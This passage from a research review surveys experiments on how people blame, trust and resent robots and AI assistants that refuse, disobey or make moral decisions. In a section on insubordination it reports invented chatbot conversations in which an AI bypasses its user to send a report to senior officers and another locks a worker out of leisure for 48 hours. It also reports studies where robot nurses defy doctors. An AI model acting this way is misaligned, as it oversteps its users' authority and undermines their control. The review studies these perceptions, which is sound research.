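Readers blamed the man considerably more for switching the train than for holding back. They blamed the robot almost as much for holding back as for switching, according to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. They blamed the robot more than the man for holding back.

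The table shows average blame in two later sets of experiments, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) and *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021). Participants rated blame on a slider that apparently ran from 0 to 100. In the "chute" version, saving the four miners means dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks, which also kills one worker.

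| Experiment | Holding back (robot / human) | Sacrificing one (robot / human) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, US, switch, picture of a mechanical robot | 31.4 / 27.8 | 24.0 / 47.9 |
| 2016, US, chute, text only | 26.4 / 22.3 | 26.4 / 53.0 |
| 2016, US, chute, picture of a mechanical robot | 38.7 / 32.2 | 33.6 / 49.9 |
| 2021, Japan, switch | 30.4 / 22.0 | 36.3 / 38.3 |
| 2021, Japan and US, chute | 23.7 / 14.3 | 42.4 / 41.2 |

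In every row, the robot gets only about 4 to 9 points more blame than the human for holding back. In the 2016 experiments, the bigger difference was that people blamed the robot much less than the human for killing the one miner. This may be partly because these averages include people who thought a robot couldn't deserve blame at all, many of whom set the slider to zero. Komatsu and colleagues left such people out.

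The effect is small and does not always appear. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans in which it averaged a quarter of a standard deviation. It did not appear in another of the 2016 experiments, which had 941 participants. It also disappeared when the story drew attention to the victim by saying that the agent might direct the train "toward the single miner".

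Blame also differed from dislike. Malle and Scheutz asked 633 people how far they would trust the agent, how intelligent it seemed and how well its coworkers liked it. People rated both humans and machines more favorably when they switched the train than when they held back. They blamed the repairman more when he switched the train, but also found him more intelligent and trustworthy. So if people blame a machine for holding back, that doesn't show they like it less than a human who does the same.

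### Pictures of the robot

Malle and Scheutz also wanted to know what kind of robot people had in mind. They illustrated the story with a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot or a stationary AI that watched the mine through cameras. The text about the two robots was identical. People blamed the mechanical robot more for holding back than for acting, but they blamed the human, the humanoid robot and the AI more for acting.

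The researchers tentatively conclude that a humanlike appearance leads people to judge a robot as they would a person. But a direct comparison of the two robots in the first experiment found no statistically significant difference (*p* = .11), so people may not judge the mechanical robot differently from the humanlike one.

A writing assistant has more in common with the stationary AI than with either robot. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no clear picture of an AI and relied on their general sense of right and wrong. People were also more likely to say that the AI couldn't deserve blame. In the illustrated version of the last experiment, 45% said this of the AI, compared with 26% for the robots. In Strawson's terms, many onlookers take the objective attitude toward a machine even when it has let four people die.

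### Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues first gave the switch story to 503 people in Japan, then the chute story to Japanese students and American online workers. They expected the Japanese participants to be more willing to treat a robot as a moral agent, and the results supported this. In the second experiment, 19% of the Japanese participants who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment or blamed its designers instead, compared with 25% of the Americans.

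The Japanese participants were also more willing to let a robot make the sacrifice than a human. About 51% said it was permissible for the robot to open the chute, and 40% said so for the human. Among Americans, the figures were 55% for the robot and 57% for the human.

Despite these differences, the extra blame for a robot that held back did not differ detectably between the countries. It was not significant among the Americans alone, however, and an earlier Japanese study had found no such pattern. The gap was widest among people who had said opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent hadn't done it. In both countries, they blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human. People seem to forgive a human more easily than a robot for a moral choice they would have made differently.

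### Why people forgive the repairman

Malle and colleagues concluded that people expect robots more strongly than humans to sacrifice one person for several. If so, a robot that holds back would violate a stricter rule than a human who does. But Komatsu and colleagues reanalyzed permissibility judgments from the 2015 research and found no significant difference between the robot (74%) and the human (65%). Their own American participants didn't distinguish between robots and humans either. Malle and Scheutz (2021) likewise conclude in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, an overview of research on life-and-death decisions, that people impose the same norms on humans and machines.

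Komatsu and colleagues suggest that readers can more easily imagine what the human went through. Most people can picture a repairman who knows how many lives he could save and still can't bring himself to kill somebody, but they have no such story about a robot. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, add that a robot that does nothing in a crisis may make people wonder why anyone gave it the job. On that view, the blame is closer to a complaint about useless equipment than to resentment.

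The mining story is also a poor match for a refusal. Nobody gives the robot an order, and it offers no reason for holding back. Four people also die as a result, whereas the colleague who turned down the advertisement harmed nobody. Readers who blame the robot may be reacting only to the deaths.

Advice is a little closer to the advertisement case, because an adviser has to take a position. Sundvall and colleagues describe an experiment by Starr and colleagues (2021) in which people read about human and robot advisers in a similar dilemma. When the advisers recommended holding back, people considered the human more ethical and less blameworthy than the robot. A robot may therefore get less credit than a person for speaking up for the same principle.

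### Canceling a missile strike

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) uses a military story that involves disobedience. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI has orders to launch a missile at a terrorist target. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, launching would stop an attack but could kill a child, while canceling would save the child but risk the attack.

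Readers blamed the human pilot more for canceling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for either. Sundvall and colleagues point out that the AI also got less blame than the pilot for disobeying, which in this story meant refusing to kill. This is the opposite of what happens in the mine.

The chain of command may explain the difference. The pilot has a superior's order to launch and defies it by cancelling. Readers seem to see an AI as less bound by military duty, so they excuse it less for launching under orders and blame it less for cancelling. The difference between the pilot and the AI shrank when the story left both free to decide for themselves, which fits this explanation.

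O'Connor and Monin concluded that people dislike human moral rebels partly for breaking with their group, whatever their reasons. If onlookers don't think of a machine as a member of the group, they may not dislike it for that reason. But these readers were onlookers. Someone who has just given a chatbot an instruction is in the commander's position, and may care much more about being obeyed.

### Disobeying a doctor

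*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) is the study that comes closest to measuring approval of a machine's principled refusal. In its story, set in 2035, a patient won't take their medicine, and a doctor has told the nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure that they do. The nurse has reason to think the medicine isn't absolutely necessary, and either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor and respects the patient's wishes.

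In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library rated the nurse's decision on ten seven-point scales, including whether it was morally right and whether it was inhumane. They rated nurses who disobeyed more favorably than nurses who obeyed, and the gap was larger for robots than for humans. Robot and human nurses received similar ratings when they disobeyed, but the robot scored about a point lower than the human when it obeyed.

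Three more experiments, with 981, 267 and 500 people, supported this finding. It did not depend on whether the story described the nurse as competent or whether the patient later died. The last experiment also varied whether the order came from a human doctor or an AI. The comparison between robot and human nurses stayed about the same, which suggests that onlookers don't especially resent machines for defying people.

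Laakasuo and colleagues had also read a similar story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. The robot itself bothered them because nobody could reason with it, and they were more afraid of a machine that never questions an order than of one that does. One woman said that a human nurse could at least ask the doctor what the order meant.

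But readers of the nursing story had good reason to side with the refusal, and they might be less generous about one they consider silly. In Sundvall and colleagues' experiments, a human or robot lifeguard can save either two drunken motorboaters who caused a crash or the innocent fisherman whose boat they hit. In the first experiment, people judged the robot more harshly for saving the motorboaters than for saving the fisherman, although saving the motorboaters saves more lives. They judged the human about the same for either choice. Across the experiments, judgments of robots and humans differed most when the decision broke the norm that people cared about.

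An onlooker who thinks the air purifier advertisement is harmless might therefore tolerate a colleague's moral objections but not the assistant's. Viewers similarly turned against the robot Pepper when it scolded a student over a mere hint in a board game. People can have either reaction without feeling guilty themselves.

### Ratings of empathic and constructive refusals

Onlookers trust a robot more when it refuses a dangerous order. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, present the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation for training robots to decide when and how to refuse. To make the simulated people more realistic, they first asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate a robot's responses in ten short scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity.

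| The robot's response | Example | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | Lifts the crate despite the danger | 2.84 |
| Refuses empathically | Worries that lifting it could hurt somebody | 6.11 |
| Refuses constructively | Can't lift it safely but offers to fetch a dolly | 6.20 |

Participants thought constructive refusals were the safest and empathic refusals the most empathetic. Trust differed far less between these two kinds of refusal than between refusing and complying.

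These ratings say little about moral refusals in particular. The crate is mainly a safety problem, and "I cannot lift this safely" is closer to a technical refusal than to an ethical one. All the orders were clearly risky, so the robot that complied was behaving badly in every scenario. Kuzmenko and Shvai didn't have people rate a blunt refusal or a human worker who refused. (Their benchmark also reports high "trust" for some of the trained robots, but those figures come from simulated partners.)

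### Approval without much credit

People can approve of a decision without admiring whoever made it. The nursing scale mostly measures approval of the decision, and trust in a robot may only mean confidence that it won't injure anyone. Researchers don't seem to have asked people directly how much praise a machine deserves for refusing on principle, or whether refusing showed integrity. Nahar and colleagues did ask about integrity, but only for refusals to guess at an answer, and the response was lukewarm.

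Indirect evidence suggests that any praise for such a robot would be weak. In *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?*, Shank, North and colleagues (2021) found that people make weaker judgments of both virtue and vice about AI systems than about humans. They attributed the difference to how much mind people saw in the agent, and more to its perceived ability to feel than to its perceived ability to think. An AI assistant that declines to deceive buyers would therefore seem less honest than a human colleague who does the same, because it doesn't seem to feel anything about the buyers.

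In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, some participants did not give a robot credit for its advice even when they agreed with it. One did not completely trust the system's moral reasoning, though they granted that it probably had decent information behind its suggestion. Another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The second comment may be plain distrust, but the first shows that someone can accept a machine's advice without regarding the machine as a moral authority.

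Machines have one advantage over human rebels because people find it harder to question a machine's motives. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered an AI that either enforced moral rules or made moral decisions. They were more favorable to the AI that enforced rules (an average of 47 against 34). When explaining their answers, 35% of the rule-enforcement group mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the moral-decision group.

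So an onlooker is unlikely to think the assistant is showing off for the boss, as they might with the colleague. They may also prefer that it apply the company's rule against deceptive advertising rather than judge the brief for itself. But the study is about who should do a job, and people may welcome an incorruptible rule enforcer in general without admiring it when it refuses a request.

### Insubordination

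Robots that disobey doctors have met with approval, but most people in one study objected to a chatbot that disobeyed its user. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved. In one, a user asks for a weather analysis for a military operation. The AI bypasses the user and sends the analysis to senior officers, calling the commander's approval "inconsequential". Twenty of the 28 called this bad behavior. Their complaints included acting without permission, insubordination and failing to defer. Most of the five with mixed feelings thought the AI was probably right to put safety first, even if it broke protocol.

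In another conversation, a worker asks an AI for some leisure, and the AI refuses and locks them out of everything except work for 48 hours so that they will meet a deadline. Twenty-one people called this bad. Several objected that the AI had gone beyond being a tool or acted as if it knew better than the human. Even when the AI insulted a user who had asked for a confidence boost, many complained that it hadn't done what the user wanted. Banks concludes that more of them saw this as the AI not being "appropriately subservient", or as a job that needs a human, than as harm.

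None of these chatbots refused a wrongful request on principle. Most were rude or domineering, and people would presumably dislike a human assistant who behaved the same way, though Banks didn't test that. The interviews show that people readily complain about disobedient machines for a reason unrelated to feeling reproached.

Because that complaint is about rank, a manager can make it even about an assistant that ignores a perfectly innocent brief. Someone who feels reproached need not have any authority over the refuser, but must have done something that the refusal seems to condemn. In the advertisement case, the two grievances belong to different people. The manager gave the order and can complain that the assistant defied it. The employee gave no order and only did the job that the assistant then turned down. (An employee who thinks that software should always obey people might still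 be indignant on the manager's behalf.)

An informal reader poll suggests that people care a lot about who has authority over a robot. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* asked whether care robots should obey unhealthy requests, including a request for junk food from Jack, who has had a stroke. Across 325 responses, opinions depended heavily on who owned the robot. Ownership affects whether Jack is entitled to give the robot orders, but it doesn't change how bad junk food is for him or whether a robot could disapprove of his diet.

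Some complaints fit both grievances. Banks's interviewees objected to an AI that thought itself better than a human, which sounds a little like meat-eaters calling vegetarians self-righteous. But the AI with the weather report boasted of a superior analysis, and the one that locked the computer claimed to know best how the worker should spend their time, while neither claimed to be morally better than the user.

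An assistant that objected to the advertisement but wrote it anyway would help show whether people resent the disobedience or the implied criticism. Its obedience should satisfy someone who minds insubordination, but its objection could still sting an employee who had written the first version without protest.

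## Is the annoyance just distrust of machines making moral decisions?

Even an assistant that objected to the air purifier advertisement but wrote it anyway might irritate someone who thinks software shouldn't have moral opinions. That person could agree that the advertisement deceives buyers and still want a human to say so. If many people feel this way, they could dislike a machine's moral refusal as much as a moral rebel's without feeling judged by the machine.

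### Aversion to algorithms and its opposite

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a distrust of machine judgment in forecasting experiments and called it algorithm aversion. People who had seen an algorithm make forecasts and err became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. Later research, which Hüholt and Szech (2026) review in *Trusting machines with morality*, suggests that the aversion is especially strong when a decision has a moral side.

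Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. When people made numerical estimates and forecasts, they gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, since people may trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake.

Chatbot users have often seen chatbots make mistakes, such as the refusals of lighthearted jokes in Pasch's data. Someone whose assistant has refused to write a harmless joke may well dismiss its objection to a deceptive advertisement. An algorithm that predicts sales can regain trust by predicting accurately, but it is much harder for an assistant to build a record of being right about ethics.

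### Driving, parole, surgery and missile strikes

The best-known evidence on moral decisions comes from Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Online workers in the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making a life-and-death decision or deciding whether to parole a prisoner. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make the decision.

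| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The machine scored lower every time, including when its decision turned out well. People rated a computer that had chosen a successful operation about the same as a doctor whose patient had died. Another experiment compared a failed missile strike with one that killed the terrorist and only slightly injured some bystanders. The good outcome raised ratings of both the human and the machine, but the gap between them did not change detectably.

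So people were not just worried that machines would choose badly, and the same may be true of refusals. Even if the employee knew the assistant was right about the advertisement, they might still feel that the judgment was not the assistant's to make.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to machines making moral decisions partly to the limited mind people see in machines. In the experiment with the failed operation, participants rated the doctor's capacity for experience (feeling) at 3.96 out of 5 and the computer's at 1.12. The gap in agency (thinking and planning) was smaller. Both gaps statistically accounted for part of the computer's lower acceptability, but when the operation succeeded, only the agency gap did.

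These are correlations, and only one experiment tried to change how much of a mind a machine seemed to have. Participants heard the medical computer speak either in a flat voice, saying it had no emotions, or in an expressive one, saying it had them. The expressive version seemed somewhat more capable of feeling, but participants did not find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker. Bigman and Gray suspect that a computer with feelings also unnerved them. The evidence for a causal link is better for humans. When the researchers described a colonel as less able to think or to feel, participants found it less acceptable for him to order a strike.

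Two other results suggest when people will put up with a machine. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. When another group had to choose between the doctor and the computer, only 7% chose the computer if both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did if the computer's rate was 95%. But the advantage had to be obvious, as a better success rate made no clear difference when people rated only one of the two.

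A refusal is in some ways more like advice than like these decisions. The computer in the story decides what happens to a child, but the writing assistant decides only what it will write, and the employee can still write the advertisement. People who want a human to have the final say might therefore accept the objection and resent only the lost help.

Bigman and Gray also point out that they did not test decisions without moral content, so some of the aversion may have nothing to do with morality. Their participants were onlookers, like most readers of stories about robots. The experiments show that onlookers object to machines making moral decisions for reasons that don't depend on guilt, but they did not test what guilt would add.

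### Two predictions from a missing mind

When people see less mind in an assistant, they should be more averse to its making moral decisions but expect less reproach from it. Someone who believes that the assistant neither thinks nor feels has good reason to say it shouldn't be making moral decisions, and will probably override it or rephrase the request until it complies. But that person has little reason to feel looked down on, so the refusal should hurt less even though it seems more presumptuous.

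An employee might not be hurt by the assistant's refusal because they find it ridiculous. A scale that measured only liking would miss this. People might like the assistant and the principled colleague equally little, but be annoyed at the assistant for presuming to judge and at the colleague for making them feel judged.

Some evidence suggests that people tolerate an offence more easily when the offender lacks a mind. In their review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff report that discrimination by a machine outrages people less than discrimination by a human. They suggest that people suspect only the human of discriminating on purpose. Strawson's account of resentment would predict this, since discrimination can express contempt. However, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. A crash injures people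 without insulting them, so it is a poorer guide than discrimination to how they would take a reproach.

How much mind people see in a machine can also change. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found that people infer moral competence, and even moral motivation, from intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI as more moral, and also more dangerous, after reading about a breakthrough that made it much more intelligent than they had before. So as assistants get better at their work, users may object less to their having moral opinions but find those opinions harder to dismiss.

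### When the verdict is favorable

The two explanations also imply different reactions when the machine approves. Suppose the assistant reads the employee's advertisement and, without being asked, says it is honest. Someone who dislikes machines making moral judgments should still be at least a little annoyed, because the assistant has made one, while someone who fears reproach should be relieved.

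*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, the researchers' account of two experiments, describes a similar comparison. Participants read about an employee who had refused to help a selfish coworker. Most rated the refusal as neither good nor bad. They then learned that a human or AI manager had called it either good or bad. They accepted the AI's verdict about as readily as the human's, but were somewhat less willing to accept a negative verdict from either.

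In the second experiment, participants saw a human manager and an AI manager disagree about the refusal. They favored the AI over the human only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. The researchers speculate that a human who approves may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI seems only to be applying a rule.

If people generally disliked moral judgments by machines, they should have rejected the AI's verdicts more often in both experiments. But the researchers deliberately chose a case on which people had no firm opinion, and the verdict was about somebody else, whereas an employee who has already handed in the advertisement has an opinion to defend.

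Two experiments in Hüholt's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), showed some of this defensiveness. Participants watched an AI decide either a trolley-type dilemma or a similar case involving only property damage, and could then ask it to explain. The trolley-type dilemma made them more motivated to protect their existing views. More defensive participants were less likely to want the explanation, and there were signs that this link was stronger when the AI had disagreed with them.

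If people thought a machine's moral opinions were worthless, they would have little reason to get defensive. The finding therefore fits poorly with the idea that people simply dismiss machines on moral questions. But defending an opinion is different from defending one's decency, and the experiments had no human decision-maker for comparison. People might have been even more defensive with a person.

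### Letting a machine decide

Aversion also seems to depend on whose decision the machine is taking over. Hüholt and Szech gave people a real choice between two donations, a $5 mosquito net for one child or $7 worth of vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, half the participants could hand the decision to another participant, and half could hand it to an AI. The researchers told them almost nothing about how either would decide, and those who delegated never learned the outcome.

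| Experiment | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people in Germany, mostly students | 7% | 17% |
| 4,843 people in Germany and the United States | 18% | 28% |
| The larger group, when the donation was real | 16% | 30% |
| The larger group, when it was hypothetical | 21% | 26% |

Most people decided for themselves, but those who could delegate to an AI did so more often than those who could delegate to a person. Bigman and Gray's results would suggest the opposite. The difference may be partly because Bigman and Gray compared machines with a doctor, a colonel and a parole committee, while the human alternative here was a stranger with no special qualifications. People can prefer an AI to a stranger without considering it a good moral judge.

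Hüholt and Szech think the main reason is that people can conveniently shift responsibility onto an AI. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the drop was larger when they delegated to an AI. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, people delegated more to the AI and less to the person. Those who could delegate to an AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Among those who could delegate only to a person, the rating of AI was 2.47 either way. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into trusting an AI when they want it to relieve them of a hard choice.

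The shift in ratings is small. But if people raise their opinion of a machine's moral competence when it suits them, they could also lower it for the same reason. When an assistant has just declined to imitate an employee's advertisement, the employee has a motive to decide that computers know nothing about ethics. That would be the defense Monin described, in which people call the refuser naive so they don't have to take the refusal seriously.

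Some of what looks like aversion to machines making moral decisions may be a response to reproach, which makes the two harder to separate. If so, involved participants should rate the machine's moral competence lower than observers do after the same refusal. A general belief that machines can't judge right and wrong should be about equally common in both groups. Hüholt and Szech's experiments can't settle the question, because nobody in them had done anything wrong and neither delegate could refuse.

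People may also like involving a machine because it makes selfishness easier. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and someone else. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, even though this took much longer, and they gave the other person significantly less than those who did not. The researchers suggest that involving the AI made keeping the money feel less wrong, although stingier people may have been more likely to choose it. Either way, a machine that refused would remove some of the comfort that made it attractive.

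### Moral advice and moral appeals

A refusal on moral grounds also gives the employee a reason to withdraw the advertisement. Studies of advice suggest that people are not very hard to persuade this way, though they should be if they distrust machines on moral matters. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) state the conclusion of their experiments in their title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Giving good reasons made a chatbot's advice no more persuasive than giving none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

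*Justification optional* reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,269 people. Participants accepted advice on a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with an argument, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. If refusals work the same way, a user may take "I won't write this" as a sign that something is wrong with the brief without weighing the reason that follows.

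People don't seem to find machines' moral reasoning poor. The Psychologist reports an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues in which 286 people compared human and AI evaluations of social transgressions. They tended to rate the AI evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. But when other researchers presented identical moral advice as coming from a human or a machine, people trusted the machine less. Even those who agreed with the machine expected to disagree with it in future.

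Machines appear to do worse at getting people to give something up. In *How Human–Chatbot Interaction Impairs Charitable Giving*, Zhou, Fei and colleagues (2022) analysed existing data and ran two experiments using imagined scenarios. They concluded that dealing with a chatbot instead of a person makes people less charitable. An appeal for money works partly because donors don't want to look mean to whoever is asking, and they may care less about looking mean to a chatbot.

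Monin's distinction between moral confusion and anticipated reproach helps explain how people could take a machine's moral advice and still be less moved by its appeals. Advice can make people unsure whether an act is right if they think the adviser might have a point, but they feel shame in front of the adviser only if they believe it can disapprove. An assistant's refusal could leave the employee worried about the advertisement but not embarrassed in front of the assistant. This is a guess, because no study has compared the two effects directly, and giving to charity differs from defending one's past conduct.

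### Opposing AI on principle

Some people object to a moral machine because it is a machine. The psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) studies how attitudes toward AI have turned from preferences into convictions about good and evil. She and her colleagues analyzed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), headline writers moralized AI slightly more than they did vaccines or genetically modified organisms, and this moralization rose most sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

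Headlines reflect what journalists write, so the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans. A majority of those who opposed AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. Bigman and Gray's participants likewise objected to the medical computer even when the operation succeeded. Opinions about AI in art, legal work, chatbots and romantic companionship were also correlated, which suggests they may come from one general attitude.

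Such opponents might intensely dislike an assistant that refuses, but they would also dislike one that obeys. They are also a minority, since an earlier version of the study, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most participants did not oppose using AI. People who think it wrong to use a chatbot presumably seldom use one, so it has few chances to refuse them. Principled opposition is therefore unlikely to explain much of the annoyance among regular chatbot users. It could matter more in an experiment in which members of the general public read about a machine's refusal.

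Measuring general opposition might not be enough to rule out distrust as the explanation. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (Eriksson, 2025) uses a survey of 587 Americans and a list of 100 AI applications to argue that moral resistance varies predictably by application. Someone could be happy for an AI to write advertisements but object to an AI vetting them.

People who refuse to use AI on principle are also moral rebels. A colleague who refuses to use the writing assistant because they think it's wrong could make the employee feel judged for using it, whatever the assistant says about the advertisement.

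## Would a more humanlike machine be resented more?

The assistant that declined the air purifier advertisement could be a bare text box, or it could have a name, a face and a sympathetic manner. People who oppose AI on principle would presumably dislike either. Other people may feel more judged by the humanlike assistant, because it seems to have an opinion of the advertisement and to have chosen not to write it. But they may also accept its objection more readily, because it seems to care about the buyers.

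### What makes a machine seem human

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people are more likely to anthropomorphize something when their knowledge of human beings comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they need to understand and predict what the thing will do, and when they lack human company. A pair of eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger the first condition, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*.

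A refusal could itself create the second condition, because an assistant that won't write an ordinary-looking advertisement is more puzzling than one that obeys. People are more likely to explain behavior by intentions when it is hard to interpret, according to the summary of the theory in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*.

Designers don't fully control how human a machine seems. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish the human features that designers build in from the human qualities that users attribute. People sometimes see intentions in plain software but nothing human in a robot with a carefully made face. If a robot backs away from someone, one observer may think it is frightened and another that it is being polite. An assistant's refusal could likewise look like conscience,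 corporate caution or a malfunction.

Studies of humanlike machines vary how the machine looks, how it talks or what people believe about its mind, and often more than one of these at once. The differences matter because there is evidence that a robot's face leads people to credit it with feelings and a sense of right and wrong, while arms and hands mainly lead them to think it can act on the world. Phillips and de Visser, who cite this evidence, suggest that hospital designers might leave out some facial cues so that patients don't mistake a robot for a moral decision-maker.

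Speech may matter more than looks for a writing assistant. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) introduced each of 121 people to one of three versions of a customer service chatbot. Participants rated how human it seemed on nine seven-point scales, including free will, intentions and a mind of its own. "The Automated Customer Service Center" averaged 2.38. A version named Jamie that said "I" averaged 4.14, and Jamie with a picture of a face averaged 4.39. The name and first-person speech accounted for most of the increase.

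These ratings support the case for more resentment. An assistant that seems to have a mind can seem to disapprove, and if it seems to have free will, its refusal can look like a choice to turn down a job that the employee accepted. Many chatbots use the word "I", so they may create some of this impression even without a face.

### Guilt over a burger

In *When Machines Stir Our Conscience*, Mücksch, Brendel and Siems (2026) report two experiments, with 239 and 243 people, on whether a humanlike machine makes people feel guiltier, a separate question from whether they resent it more. Participants imagined being hungry and put together a burger meal in an app meant to help them eat healthily. A humanlike chatbot accompanied them as they ordered in the first experiment, and they used an ordinary point-and-click screen in the second.

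About half of the participants in each experiment received a warning about the health consequences of their choices. About half saw pictures of handwashing, which the researchers expected to relieve guilt. Everyone rated their shame, guilt, embarrassment, regret and disgust, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.19 | 2.42 |
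| Chatbot, with handwashing pictures | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| Point-and-click screen | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| Point-and-click screen, with handwashing pictures | 1.41 | 1.76 |

Without the handwashing pictures, the chatbot's warning raised negative feelings by more than a point, while the warning on the ordinary screen had no clear effect. Of the people who saw no handwashing pictures, 52% changed their order after the chatbot's warning, compared with 22% of those who received no warning. Mücksch and colleagues argue that users are more prone to guilt with a humanlike chatbot because they treat it as a social agent aware of social norms.

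The contrast between the two interfaces is less reliable than it looks. The researchers tested them in separate experiments, so the two groups of people may have differed from the start. Among people who received no warning, those who used the ordinary screen felt worse than those who used the chatbot, for no obvious reason. This left less room for a warning to make the ordinary-screen users feel worse. Among people who were warned, the chatbot produced stronger feelings than the ordinary screen without the handwashing pictures (2.42 against 1.72) but hardly any difference with them (1.85 against 1.76). The comparison also can't show whether the chatbot's human features mattered or whether any chatbot would have had the same effect.

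Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a humanlike machine can make people feel bad about something they have just chosen, though it does not show that they resented the machine. People who saw no handwashing were about as satisfied with the chatbot with a warning (4.67) as without one (4.65). The Utrecht students likewise felt worse about themselves without turning against the refuser. But the satisfaction questions were about whether the chatbot had done a good job, and people can resent someone for doing a job well. Also, a burger mainly harms the person who eats it, whereas a misleading advertisement harms other people.

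### Embarrassing purchases

People are often less embarrassed in front of a machine than in front of a person, as with the pharmacy robot. That advantage may shrink as the machine becomes more humanlike. In an experiment in *Conversations with Machines* (Jin, Walker and Reczek, 2021), 1,316 people imagined looking for anti-diarrheal pills in an online drugstore. Their average willingness to engage was 3.67 with a standard chatbot, 3.26 with one that looked and talked more like a person, and 2.95 with a human agent. The difference between the humanlike chatbot and the human agent was not statistically significant.

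In a later article, *Avoiding embarrassment online*, the same researchers argue that people prefer chatbots because they see only a limited mind in them. Roddel (2025), writing for the University of Notre Dame, reports that the preference holds even when people shop alone at home, so people can feel embarrassed without bystanders.

In one experiment from *The Effect of Anticipated Embarrassment on the Preference for Using Chatbots* (Sengupta, Chatterjee and Parker, 2021), 398 people imagined searching a website with either a chatbot named Emma or a search bar, which is even less humanlike. People were about equally willing to use either when the subject was furniture assembly, but when it was preventing sexually transmitted disease, they were clearly less willing to use Emma (5.21 on a nine-point scale) than the search bar (6.32).

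Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to social presence, the sense of being with somebody else. But people offered Emma expected, if anything, to feel less embarrassed than those offered the search bar (4.62 against 5.18). They may have avoided Emma to prevent the embarrassment, or they may have thought a search bar was better suited to a private question.

The two studies suggest that people with something to hide prefer a search bar to a chatbot, and a plain chatbot to one that resembles a person. Human features may have this effect by making people more afraid of a machine's judgment. But needing pills is no moral failing, and neither Emma nor the drugstore chatbot criticized anyone. Participants were also choosing which to use, while the employee can't choose whether the assistant refuses.

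### Jamie and the angry customer

To study why customers sometimes turn against humanlike chatbots, Crolic and colleagues began with 461,689 chats between a phone company's customers and its chatbot, which had a woman's name and a cartoon face. Among customers who used angry words, those who addressed the chatbot by name rated it lower than those who didn't. Using the name made no clear difference among the other customers. Use of the name is a rough measure of how human the chatbot seemed, because customers used it only about three times per hundred chats, and an angry customer who uses it may be scolding the chatbot.

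Experiments gave clearer evidence. In one, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken shortly before a trip. Some read a version with extra delays and unhelpful phone calls, meant to make them angry. All the participants then dealt with either Jamie or the Automated Customer Service Center and rated it from one to five stars.

| Customer's mood | Automated Customer Service Center | Jamie |
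|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad (a separate experiment) | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Jamie did worse with angry customers and better with sad ones. The difference among neutral customers was not statistically significant. In other experiments, angry customers also thought less of Jamie's company and were less willing to buy from it.

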